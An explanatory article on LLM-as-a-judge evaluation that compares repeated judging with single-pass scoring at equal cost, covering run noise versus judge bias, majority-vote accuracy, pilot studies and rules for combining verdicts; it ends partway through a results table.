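# Comparing repeated LLM judging with single-pass scoring at equal cost: effects on accuracy, ranking and calibration

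## Repeated judges, single-pass scorers and why cost must be equal

In AI evaluation, a judge is a large language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Researchers began using judges because many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply or a faithful summary, have no answer key that a program could check against, and human graders are slow and expensive. A judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, so many evaluators ask it several times and combine the results. They pay for every call, so whether the repetition is worthwhile depends on what else the same money could buy.

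LLM judges supply the scores behind public leaderboards such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Companies also use them in tests that new releases must pass and to monitor live products, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes. *SpecEval* (2025) uses developers' own models to check whether their systems follow the developers' published guidelines. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is often the reward a model learns from, and *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) warns that training then reinforces whatever bias the judge has.

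### One question, four answers

In an invented example, a ticket costs $12, children pay half, and a model must work out what two adults and three children pay. The model produces four candidate answers, and only the first, $42, is right. A judge then scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Candidate | First call | All eight calls | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $42 (right) | 8 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 8, 9, 8, 8 | 8.25 |
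| B: $36 (counts only two children) | 8 | 8, 7, 8, 6, 7, 9, 6, 7 | 7.25 |
| C: $60 (forgets the discount) | 5 | 5, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5.00 |
| D: $30 (halves every ticket) | 3 | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 |

N is the number of candidates and K is the number of judgments per item. Here N is 4, and K is either 1 or 8. A repeated judge is asked about the same item K times, and its verdicts are combined, here by averaging. The right answer ties with B when K = 1 and wins by one point when K = 8. On the third call alone, B would have won 8 to 7.

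This is pointwise judging: the judge scores each answer on its own. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers together and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They described both forms and pointed out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Four answers need four pointwise calls but six pairwise calls, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

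Pairwise and pointwise judging can also give different results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that some judges regularly picked winners between answers whose average pointwise scores differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 on a ten-point scale.

### Why the verdict changes between calls

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides these scores by a setting called temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the highest-scoring token.

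If the judge replies with only a number, chance affects just the choice of that number, but if it reasons first, chance also affects what it checks before scoring. In one run it counts the children in answer B and catches the mistake, while in another it checks the multiplication, finds it correct and gives an 8.

How much this matters depends on how close the answers are. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the scores for the same answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the ranking by mean score and the true order stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures, but the answers came from three widely separated levels, which makes ranking easy.

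Yagubyan chose the opposite case, 29 pairs of answers of similar quality, and had two small, now old OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts went against the majority. About three in ten pairs had unanimous verdicts, while 28% had more than a fifth of their verdicts go against the majority. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so some of the disagreement may come from order rather than chance.

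Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, removes much of this variation but not all of it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) re-ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on one cloud platform and saw between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flip, depending on the judge. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but the most likely one is that rounding varies with server load, as Thinking Machines explains in a technical post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The load changes how many requests the server processes together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when a model reasons at length, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain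 of reasoning.

All of this is run noise, the part of a judge's error that changes when someone asks the same question again, while the part that stays the same is judge bias. Answer B's scores vary between 6 and 9 because of noise, but their average of 7.25 is too high for a wrong answer, which is bias. More calls would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

Position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second, is well documented. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Repeating the judgment in the same order does not correct this bias.

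### Evaluators that run once

The alternative to a repeated judge is a single-pass scorer, meaning any evaluator that runs once per item. The simplest is the same judge with K = 1, and published comparisons often test only this one. It is also the weakest, because it discards information that the model has already computed.

Suppose the judge replies with only a number, and that for answer A its probabilities are 12.5% for a 7, 50% for an 8 and 37.5% for a 9. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities: 0.125 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.375 × 9 = 8.25. This equals the mean of the eight sampled scores in the table, but only because the example was built to match exactly. In general, averaging sampled scores estimates the expected score, which one pass gives directly here.

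Taking the mean of a judge's score distribution can be more accurate than using a single verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the most likely score and found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Alignment researchers also use the mean. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it to score responses, so a judge that puts 60% on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 40 yields a 34.

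The shortcut is limited when a judge reasons before scoring, because the final probabilities depend on the one chain of reasoning it happened to write. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that written reasoning narrows the spread of these probabilities. A run that missed the third child may put nearly all the probability on an 8, and only further runs can show what scores other chains of reasoning would have led to.

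A discriminative verifier is a model trained to output one number per answer in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the text, without writing anything. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so, like a judge, it can give different results when run many times. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, illustrate the difference with a word problem about streaming subscriptions, where the solution is wrong because it overlooks the word "each". A discriminative verifier rated the solution's chance of being correct at 0.999, while a generative verifier, averaged over many runs, put it at 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues picked the example to make their case, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does show the kind of error people hope written reasoning will catch.

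### Three meanings of "better"

People often use evaluators for best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers to a question and keeping the one the evaluator rates highest. The natural measure here is top-1 accuracy, the share of questions on which the highest-rated answer is the right one. On the ticket question, the eight-call judge rates the right answer highest. The single call produces a tie, and whether that gets any credit depends on the scoring rule; Lail and Markham count it as a failure.

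AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. It includes every comparison between correct and incorrect answers, not only those that decide which answer ranks first. After one call, A beats C and D and ties with B, so AUC is 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. After eight calls, it is 1. The tie lowers the single call's AUC by one sixth, but under top-1 accuracy it can make the single call lose the whole question.

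Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. Suppose someone reads the mean scores as probabilities, so that 8.25 becomes an 82.5% chance that A is correct. Testing this would normally require collecting many answers rated at about 82.5% and counting how many were right. Here the error is visible without that test, because exactly one of the four answers is right, so the four probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 235%. The eight-call judge ranked the answers perfectly, even though its scores cannot all be correct as probabilities.

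### What the extra calls could have bought

Repeated sampling was used to solve problems before it was used to grade answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took the majority answer. With Google's PaLM-540B model, this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5%, with one answer per question, to 74.4%. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed the probability-weighted score for judges because whole-number scores produced too many ties. OpenAI did not then reveal GPT-4's token probabilities, so they estimated them by sampling the model 20 times per item, using repetition as a substitute for a single-pass score. Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas in a generative verifier that averages the probability of the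 word "Yes" over 32 written checks, and compared it with discriminative verifiers that run once.

Comparing forty samples with one answer, or 32 checks with one pass, tests both the method and the budget. The same is true of the ticket question, where the eight-call judge made 32 calls and the single-call judge made four. Repetition may explain the better result, or perhaps any sensible use of eight times the budget would have done as well, such as calling a stronger model once, giving the same model longer to reason, or generating more candidate answers. If all four candidates had been wrong, no amount of judging would have found the right one. A fair test needs a matched budget, which is a limit in a stated unit, such as money or computing operations, that applies equally to every evaluator.

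Lail and Markham's results show how much the choice of comparison matters. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark built like the ticket example, with one right answer among four and scores from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 71.7% top-1 accuracy when called once per answer and 81.5% when called eight times. The eight calls cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once when a user requests several replies together. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini, also called eight times, reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost of the single GPT-5.4 call, which is about three quarters of the improvement for a fifth more money.

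That result supports repetition as well as careful accounting, since the cheap configuration was itself a repeated judge and beat one call to the larger model by 7.5 points at nearly equal cost. The single call could have done better with extended reasoning, but Lail and Markham switched that off in every condition, so they didn't test what one longer, more expensive call would have achieved. Ties also hurt the single call, because every tie counted as an error. The tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the evaluator expresses no preference, fell from 20.4% to 4.5% when the large model went from one call to eight. An expected score, read from the same single call, would have broken many of those ties at almost no extra cost.

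*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers the third alternative, more candidates. It counts the computing operations needed to generate 32 solutions to a competition mathematics problem and then check them. One written check of each solution by a generative verifier took over 50% more operations than generating the solutions, and about 76 times as many as a pass by a discriminative verifier. The second ratio partly reflects model size, since the generative verifier had some 32 billion parameters and the discriminative one 1.5 billion.

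They then gave both methods the same compute budget. The discriminative verifier, combined with a majority vote over the answers, left nearly all of the budget for generating new solutions, and it did better at modest budgets. It stayed ahead of a generative verifier that checked each solution twice until the budget reached about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to generate 35 solutions. Beyond that point, extra solutions added little, and repeated written checking did better. Which method does better at equal compute therefore depends on the size of the budget.

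## What more samples can and cannot correct

Repeated judging can reduce random variation between runs but not the judge's bias, so its benefit depends on the size of each. A short formula shows how quickly that benefit shrinks with more samples.

### Quality, bias and noise

A judge's score is the sum of three numbers:

score = true quality + judge bias + run noise

Suppose a careful human grader would give answer B on the ticket question a 4. The judge's first score for B was 8, and its average over eight calls was 7.25. If that average is close to the judge's long-run score, the 8 consists of 4 points of quality, about 3.25 of bias and about 0.75 of run noise. The fourth call gave a 6, which has the same quality and bias but run noise of about −1.25. Run noise averages zero in the long run by definition, because any error that remains in the average counts as bias.

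Averaging K scores leaves the quality and the bias as they were. Only the noise shrinks, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) shows by how much. If the calls are independent, the sum of K noise terms has K times the variance of one term. Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves the noise variance divided by K. Across many answers, then:

error variance = bias variance + noise variance / K

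Bias variance here is how much a judge's bias differs from one answer to the next. A hypothetical judge might have a bias variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1.

| K | Error variance | Typical error in points (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.563 | 0.75 |
| Endless | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A second call removes half of the noise variance, and eight calls remove seven eighths. More calls cannot bring the error variance below the bias variance of 0.5. Going from 8 calls to 16 doubles the cost and lowers the typical error by 0.04 points.

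A judge may also be too generous or too harsh by the same amount on every answer. More calls do not remove this constant error either. It cannot change which answer ranks first, but it matters when a score has to clear a pass mark. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark applied to its scores would let through too many answers.

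Whether an error counts as noise depends on what varies between calls. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating with language models, treats repeated runs, prompt wordings and choice of model as separate sources of error. The effect of a prompt's wording is bias if every call uses the same wording, but it averages out along with the noise if the wording varies at random from call to call.

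Lowering the temperature can turn error that more samples would correct into error that they cannot. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B compare pairs of answers under 48 wordings and in both orders. Two calls with the same wording and order disagreed about 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6% of the time at temperature 0, but a measure of how much the verdict depended on the wording rose almost fivefold. This is probably because a wording that makes the model slightly favor one answer at temperature 1 makes it pick that answer every time at temperature 0. Repeated calls then agree with each other even though the error remains.

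The error that repeated sampling cannot remove is often larger than the error it can. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector uses, ran a judge ten times and compared three judge models on the same outputs. Scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between runs. When judges consistently disagree, at least some of them are biased, and errors that all of them share would not appear in this comparison. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed safety ratings of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and run noise accounted for under 0.5%. That comparison somewhat understates the value of repetition, because averaging over 141 responses already cancels most of the noise. Noise matters far more when picking the best of four answers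 to one question.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

When the judge only labels an answer correct or incorrect, the usual way to combine calls is a majority vote. Let p be the probability that one call gets a particular item right. A majority of three is right if all three calls are right (probability p³) or exactly two are (probability 3p²(1 − p)). The total is 3p² − 2p³, a gain of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) over a single call. This gain is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. As more votes are added, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

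The judge might have p = 0.9 for 40% of the items on a test, p = 0.6 for another 40%, and p = 0.2 for the remaining 20%.

| Votes | Items at p = 0.9 | Items at p = 0.6 | Items at p = 0.2 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 20% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 10.4% | 66.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 2.0% | 69.7% |
| 25 | 100% | 84.6% | 0.0% | 73.9% |
| Endless | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

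As votes are added, accuracy approaches the share of items on which the judge is right more often than wrong. More votes can't correct the judge's errors on the 20% of items at p = 0.2, just as more samples can't correct bias in scores. Voting makes the judge more reliably wrong about these items. Accuracy approaches the limit slowly because the gains come almost entirely from the items at p = 0.6, where each vote carries little information. Spending nine times as much raises accuracy by 5.7 points out of a possible 16.

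Voting can also make a judge less accurate. Suppose half of the items have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4. A single call is right 65% of the time. Three votes raise accuracy to 66.2%, but five give 65.4%, nine give 63.3%, and accuracy approaches 50% as more votes are added. After three votes, accuracy on the easy items has almost no room to rise, while accuracy on the hard items keeps falling.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, described this rise and fall and derived a formula for the best number of votes when a test has two kinds of item. With a share α of easy items at p₁ and the rest at p₂, it is

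K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the half-and-half test, the formula gives 2.8, which matches the peak at three. The theorem as printed in 2024 attaches the wrong inequality to this case, as the numbers above show, but the formula holds. The same pattern appeared in practice when GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, sorted 500 factual claims into four categories. Its accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. With four categories, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other. On one claim, GPT-3.5 chose the right category 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so adding votes pushed the chance of error towards 100%.

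In practice, the gain from voting varies with how noisy the judge is. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, asked small models whether pairs of questions were duplicates. Five votes lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B by 0.06 points at temperature 0.2 and raised it by 2.57 points at temperature 2, where its single-call accuracy was lower. A large gain from voting can therefore mean that the single call was needlessly noisy. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested four models on legal documents, three-call votes fixed some wrong answers but overruled some right ones, changing accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points on 30 items.

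The same limit applies when a judge ranks whole systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts a judge needed to reliably reproduce people's preferences on 23 pairs of AI systems where those preferences were clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, often fewer than human voters needed. The larger Claude Opus failed on eight pairs at every sample size tested, and a judge called Luna failed on 16. On those pairs, the judge's win rate for the system people preferred was below one half, or too close to one half to tell.

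Generating more answers has a similar limit when the checker is imperfect. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming problems until their code passed a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and retrying does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. Several weaker models therefore could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited retries.

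### Eleven calls to recover the judge's own verdict

Yagubyan's study, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, is a common source for advice on how many calls to make. Its two judges compared each pair of answers 50 times and also scored each answer individually 50 times, for 8,700 calls in all. Run noise, meaning differences between scores for the same answer, accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the individual scores, and variation between questions accounted for the other 55.3%.

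Yagubyan attributes the 55.3% to genuine differences in quality, but the study had no human labels, so this share also includes judge bias. The split also depends on which answers were chosen. Nearly all of them were good, averaging 9.3 or 9.4 out of 10, and including some bad answers would have made noise a smaller share of the total, even with the same judge. The standard deviation of the noise, about 0.6 points, is more useful than the split. With that much noise, each answer would need about 80 calls before a gap of 0.19 points, the average for one of the judges, was twice its standard error.

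To find out how many verdicts are enough, Yagubyan repeatedly drew K verdicts at random from the 50 and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. On average, one verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three matched about 90%, eleven 95% and twenty about 97%. The 14 steadier questions reached 95% with three verdicts, while the other 15 needed 15 verdicts to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

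The study compares the judge's verdicts with its own long-run verdict, not with the correct one. Yagubyan calls the 5% of verdicts that still differ after eleven votes "incorrect", but the other 95% may be incorrect too, and the study contains some evidence that many are. With 50 votes each, the two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. If each question has one right verdict, at least one judge was wrong on each of the other seven, and more votes would not have helped much. GPT-4o-mini's majority also favored the first answer of the pair on 21 questions. GPT-4o-mini had written all of those first answers, and the larger GPT-4o had written the alternatives. Yagubyan attributes the preference mainly to position but concedes that it may be partly a preference for the judge's own writing. Both are biases that more votes would not remove.

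### The steadier judge agreed less with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) includes human labels, which the Coin Flip study lacks. A very small language model, GPT-2, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two models small enough to run on a personal computer scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

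| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation across the three calls | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. The difference in correlation could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap heavily, but the difference in average error is clear. Both judges were old and weak, and GPT-2's answers were mostly poor, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current models. The size of the noise relative to the errors is still informative. LLaMA's noise was about 0.3 points and its errors averaged 28 points, so its second and third calls could remove almost none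 of the error.

A judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be biased, for example by always picking the first answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that judges that repeated their verdicts faithfully often had severe position bias.

### Predicting the gain with a pilot

Since the benefit of repetition depends on two variances, an evaluator can estimate both on a small sample before choosing a large K. The sample needs several calls per item because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, noise cannot be measured from one run per item. It also needs labels, because statistics computed without them can mislead. In Zhu's experiment, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong and 0.523 for the error-free answer key.

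For numerical scores, the procedure has five steps.

1. Pick items at random from the kind the judge will face, say 200, and get a trusted score for each on the judge's scale.
2. Call the judge several times per item, say four, with the exact model, wording and temperature planned for the real run. If the real run will shuffle the order of answers, the pilot should shuffle it too.
3. Compute the variance of the four scores for each item, dividing by three rather than four, and average over items. This is the noise variance.
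4. Subtract the trusted score from each item's four-call average, and compute the variance of these differences across items. They still contain a quarter of the noise variance, so subtract that. What remains is the bias variance.
5. Put both numbers into the formula and read off the error variance for each K under consideration.

Suppose step 3 gives 1.0 and the differences in step 4 have a variance of 0.75. The bias variance is then 0.75 − 1.0/4 = 0.5, which matches the judge in the first table of this section. Doubling the calls from four to eight would lower the error variance from 0.75 to 0.625, a reduction of one sixth. Skipping the subtraction would count leftover noise as bias and make repetition look less useful than it is. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to estimate how much the judges on a panel differ.

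Errors in the trusted scores also enter the bias estimate, so careless labeling makes the floor look too high. The 800 calls provide only 200 independent observations of bias, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole items. The average difference estimates the judge's constant upward or downward bias, which an evaluator can subtract. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar correction for yes-or-no verdicts and shows that it depends on human labels.

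For yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluator can use the pilot to measure directly how majority voting over a few calls affects accuracy. With five recorded calls per item, they take the majority verdict of every set of three and average the accuracy.

Two calls per item can sometimes show whether more votes will raise accuracy or can add little. Liu proves that three-vote accuracy differs from single-call accuracy by at most half the share of items on which exactly one of the two calls is right. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B's calls disagreed in this way on about 0.6% of items, and the resulting bound, with allowance for sampling error, ruled out a gain of more than half a point from three or five votes. Liu also shows that for two calls to guarantee a gain, items with exactly one right call must be more than twice as common as items with two wrong calls. In two deliberately noisy settings, the guaranteed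 minimum gains from three votes were 0.70 and 0.72 points. When Liu made the third call on 1,024 items in each setting, the actual gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points.

Two calls per item give much less information about accuracy at large K. In the 40/40/20 test above, both calls would be right on 47.6% of items, one on 32.8% and neither on 19.6%. Liu's formulas then put three-vote accuracy between 62.5% and 72.0%. Single-call accuracy is 64%, within that range, so voting may not help at all. With unlimited votes, accuracy could be anywhere between 31% and 97%. Narrowing that range takes more calls per item, especially on items where the first few verdicts split, because the limit depends on whether each item's p is above or below one half.

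Feng and colleagues tested whether pilot data help in choosing between a single call and a four-call vote. They made the choice using earlier calls, then applied it to 120 new items. In five settings fixed in advance, the chosen method was on average 5.89 points more accurate than the rejected one. Across all eight settings they ran, choosing from pilot data beat always voting by 3.36 points, but beat always making a single call by only 0.88. The single call was therefore the better default in these settings, partly because some of them gave no credit for tied votes.

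## Combining several verdicts into one

Once an evaluator has collected K verdicts, counting or averaging them takes almost no extra compute, but the choice between the two can change the winner. Suppose a judge scores two answers to the ticket question in each of five calls. It gives the right answer, A, a 7 every time. It gives the wrong answer, B, an 8 in four calls and a 2 in the fifth, the only call in which it detects the missing child. B wins by four to one if the evaluator compares the scores call by call and takes a majority vote, but A wins by 7.0 to 6.8 if the evaluator averages them.

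Averaging gets this case right because the one run that reasoned correctly gave the outlying score. If the 2 had been a mistake about a correct answer, one bad run would have outweighed four good ones. A majority vote ignores how far apart the scores are, so it resists outliers but also discards evidence of serious errors.

### Votes, means and confidence weights

Averaging also separates answers more finely and makes exact ties rarer, because the mean of eight scores from 1 to 10 can take 73 values, compared with ten for a single score.

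*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several rules for combining verdicts on three datasets with human ratings, although its verdicts came from paraphrased prompts rather than repeats of one prompt. The mean correlated with the human scores at 0.54 or 0.55, and the most common verdict at 0.44 to 0.47. A stricter rule, which accepts a verdict only if more than half of the calls agree on it, reached 0.55 to 0.63, probably because it left out the items without such a majority, which are likely to be the hard ones. A version that used the mean for those items did better than the plain mean on one dataset and slightly worse on the other two.

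A confidence-weighted vote counts each verdict in proportion to how sure the judge was. In the ticket example, the fifth call would need more than four times the average weight of the other four to change the result. If the weights are probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, the other four would have to average below 25%.

Real weights rarely differ that much. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) tested several rules on eight tasks in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two answers and could prefer either or declare a tie. With 12 samples per pair, one rule weighted each vote by the average probability of the tokens in the judge's output. This weighted vote was less accurate than a plain majority on seven of the eight tasks, though never by more than 1.5 percentage points. The votes had nearly equal weights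 because the probabilities varied little between chains of reasoning. Asking the judge to state its confidence did not help either, because it almost always reported high confidence.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, found a slightly larger gain from weighting votes by confidence. They trained a pairwise judge and averaged its accuracy over four sets of test questions. A majority vote over eight samples scored 67.6%, and weighting the votes by token probabilities raised that to 68.1%. A single call at temperature zero scored 67.8%, so the plain vote used eight times as many calls without improving accuracy.

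### Using a model to merge or filter the verdicts

An evaluator can also give all K outputs to a language model and have it produce the final verdict, which takes an extra call with a long prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested two methods: having the model select the most consistent output, and having it write a new verdict based on the outputs. With 12 samples, both methods beat the majority vote on Chinese-to-English translation and factual accuracy but lost to it on the other six tasks. If the same model writes and merges the verdicts, a bias in the original verdicts can carry over to the merged one.

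Filtering removes some of the verdicts before combining the rest in the same way. DeepSeek-GRM, the main judge in the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, is a 27-billion-parameter model that writes its own criteria for a question, criticizes the candidate answers and scores each from 1 to 10. The evaluator shuffles the answers before every call and, without filtering, adds up all the scores. To filter the judgments, a second model, the meta reward model, reads each one and estimates whether it is correct. The evaluator then adds up only the scores from the better-rated half.

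In one example, DeepSeek-GRM judged two attempts at a programming problem three times. The first judgment scored both attempts 8, while the second and third favored the better attempt by 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. The meta reward model gave the tied judgment −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7, so a filter based on these ratings would have dropped the tie.

| DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy | 1 call | 8 calls | 32 calls |
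|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | 69.9% | – | – |
| Temperature 0.5, all scores added | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Temperature 0.5, better-rated half added | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

The published gains from eight calls over one call at temperature 0.5 are 2.7 points without the filter and 4.1 with it. Over one call at temperature zero, which costs the same as one at 0.5, the gains are only 0.7 and 2.1. Raising the temperature to produce varied samples made the judge 2.0 points worse, so most of the unfiltered gain only made up for that loss.

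The best number of judgments to keep depends on the task. On questions with checkable answers, keeping only the top-rated of 32 judgments gave 65.2%, keeping the top half gave 63.2%, and keeping all of them gave 60.4%. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, keeping only one gave 65.2%, keeping half gave 70.3%, and keeping all 32 gave 69.7%. This suggests that the meta reward model identifies sound reasoning better in mathematics or code than in matters of taste, where averaging over many judgments is still useful.

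Filtering roughly doubles the compute, because the meta reward model is as large as the judge and has to read every judgment, and a model needs about as many operations to read a token as to write one. By this estimate, eight filtered judgments take about as much compute as 16 unfiltered ones, yet they scored a point higher than 32 unfiltered ones. The filter adds less to the running time, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one by one. Training the filter also required judgments labeled as correct or incorrect, which plain voting does not need.

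### Fitting the rule to labeled pairs

Dadkhahi and colleagues at Google also use labels, but only to set three numbers in a formula. Their five-step method, presented at ICML 2026, replaces the majority vote when a judge may choose A, B or a tie.

1. Call the judge K times, showing the answers in each order half of the time. Count *a* votes for A, *b* votes for B and *c* ties.
2. Compute the margin, s = ½ log[(a + 1) / (b + 1)]. It is positive when A leads and negative when B leads. Adding 1 to each count keeps the logarithm finite when an answer gets no votes.
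3. Compute the tie evidence, t = log[(c + 1) / (K + 1)]. It is zero when every vote is a tie and becomes more negative as ties become rarer.
4. Convert both into probabilities with a model of three-way comparisons that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970. The probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to e^(βs), e^(−βs) and e^(η₀ + γt).
5. Choose the verdict with the smallest expected error. Confusing a tie with a preference counts as an error of 1, and naming the wrong winner counts as 2.

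The parameter β sets how much the margin matters, η₀ sets the general tendency towards ties, and γ sets how much the judge's own tie votes count. The evaluator fits all three on labeled pairs by minimizing the sum of the squared errors in two predicted probabilities for each pair, that of "B" and that of "B or a tie". Each error is the difference between the predicted probability and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false. The number of wrong verdicts would be harder to minimize directly, because it stays flat as the parameters change and then jumps.

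With all three parameters set to 1 for illustration, nine votes could give these results:

| Votes for A, B, tie | P(A) | P(B) | P(tie) | Expected error of "A" | Expected error of "tie" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | 48.0% | 40.0% | 11.9% | 0.92 | 0.88 | Tie |
| 9, 0, 0 | 84.3% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 0.24 | 0.93 | A |
| 4, 0, 5 | 51.8% | 10.4% | 37.8% | 0.59 | 0.62 | A |

A majority vote would choose A in the first two cases and a tie in the last. The fitted rule treats the 5-to-4 split as a tie, even though a tie is the least likely of the three outcomes. A tie is the safe choice because it can never be wrong by more than 1. The rule picks a winner only when that answer's probability exceeds one half. This minimizes the average error defined in step 5, but someone who counts only exact matches should choose the most probable verdict, which is A for the 5-to-4 split.

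The eight tasks were two sets of translation comparisons and six categories of RewardBench 2. In each of 100 random splits, Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted the parameters on 5% of the pairs, about 50 in a typical category, and tested the rule on the rest. The table gives pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the final verdict matched the label. The column for always answering "tie" is calculated from the share of tied labels.

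| Task | Always "tie" | Majority, 4 calls | Majority, 12 calls | Fitted, 4 calls | Fitted, 12 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 23.7% | 44.2% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Chinese to English | 18.3% | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 53.3% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Focus | 49.5% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Math | 49.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
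| Precise instruction following | 50.0% | 55.6% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
| Safety | 49.8% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Ties | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 91.8% |

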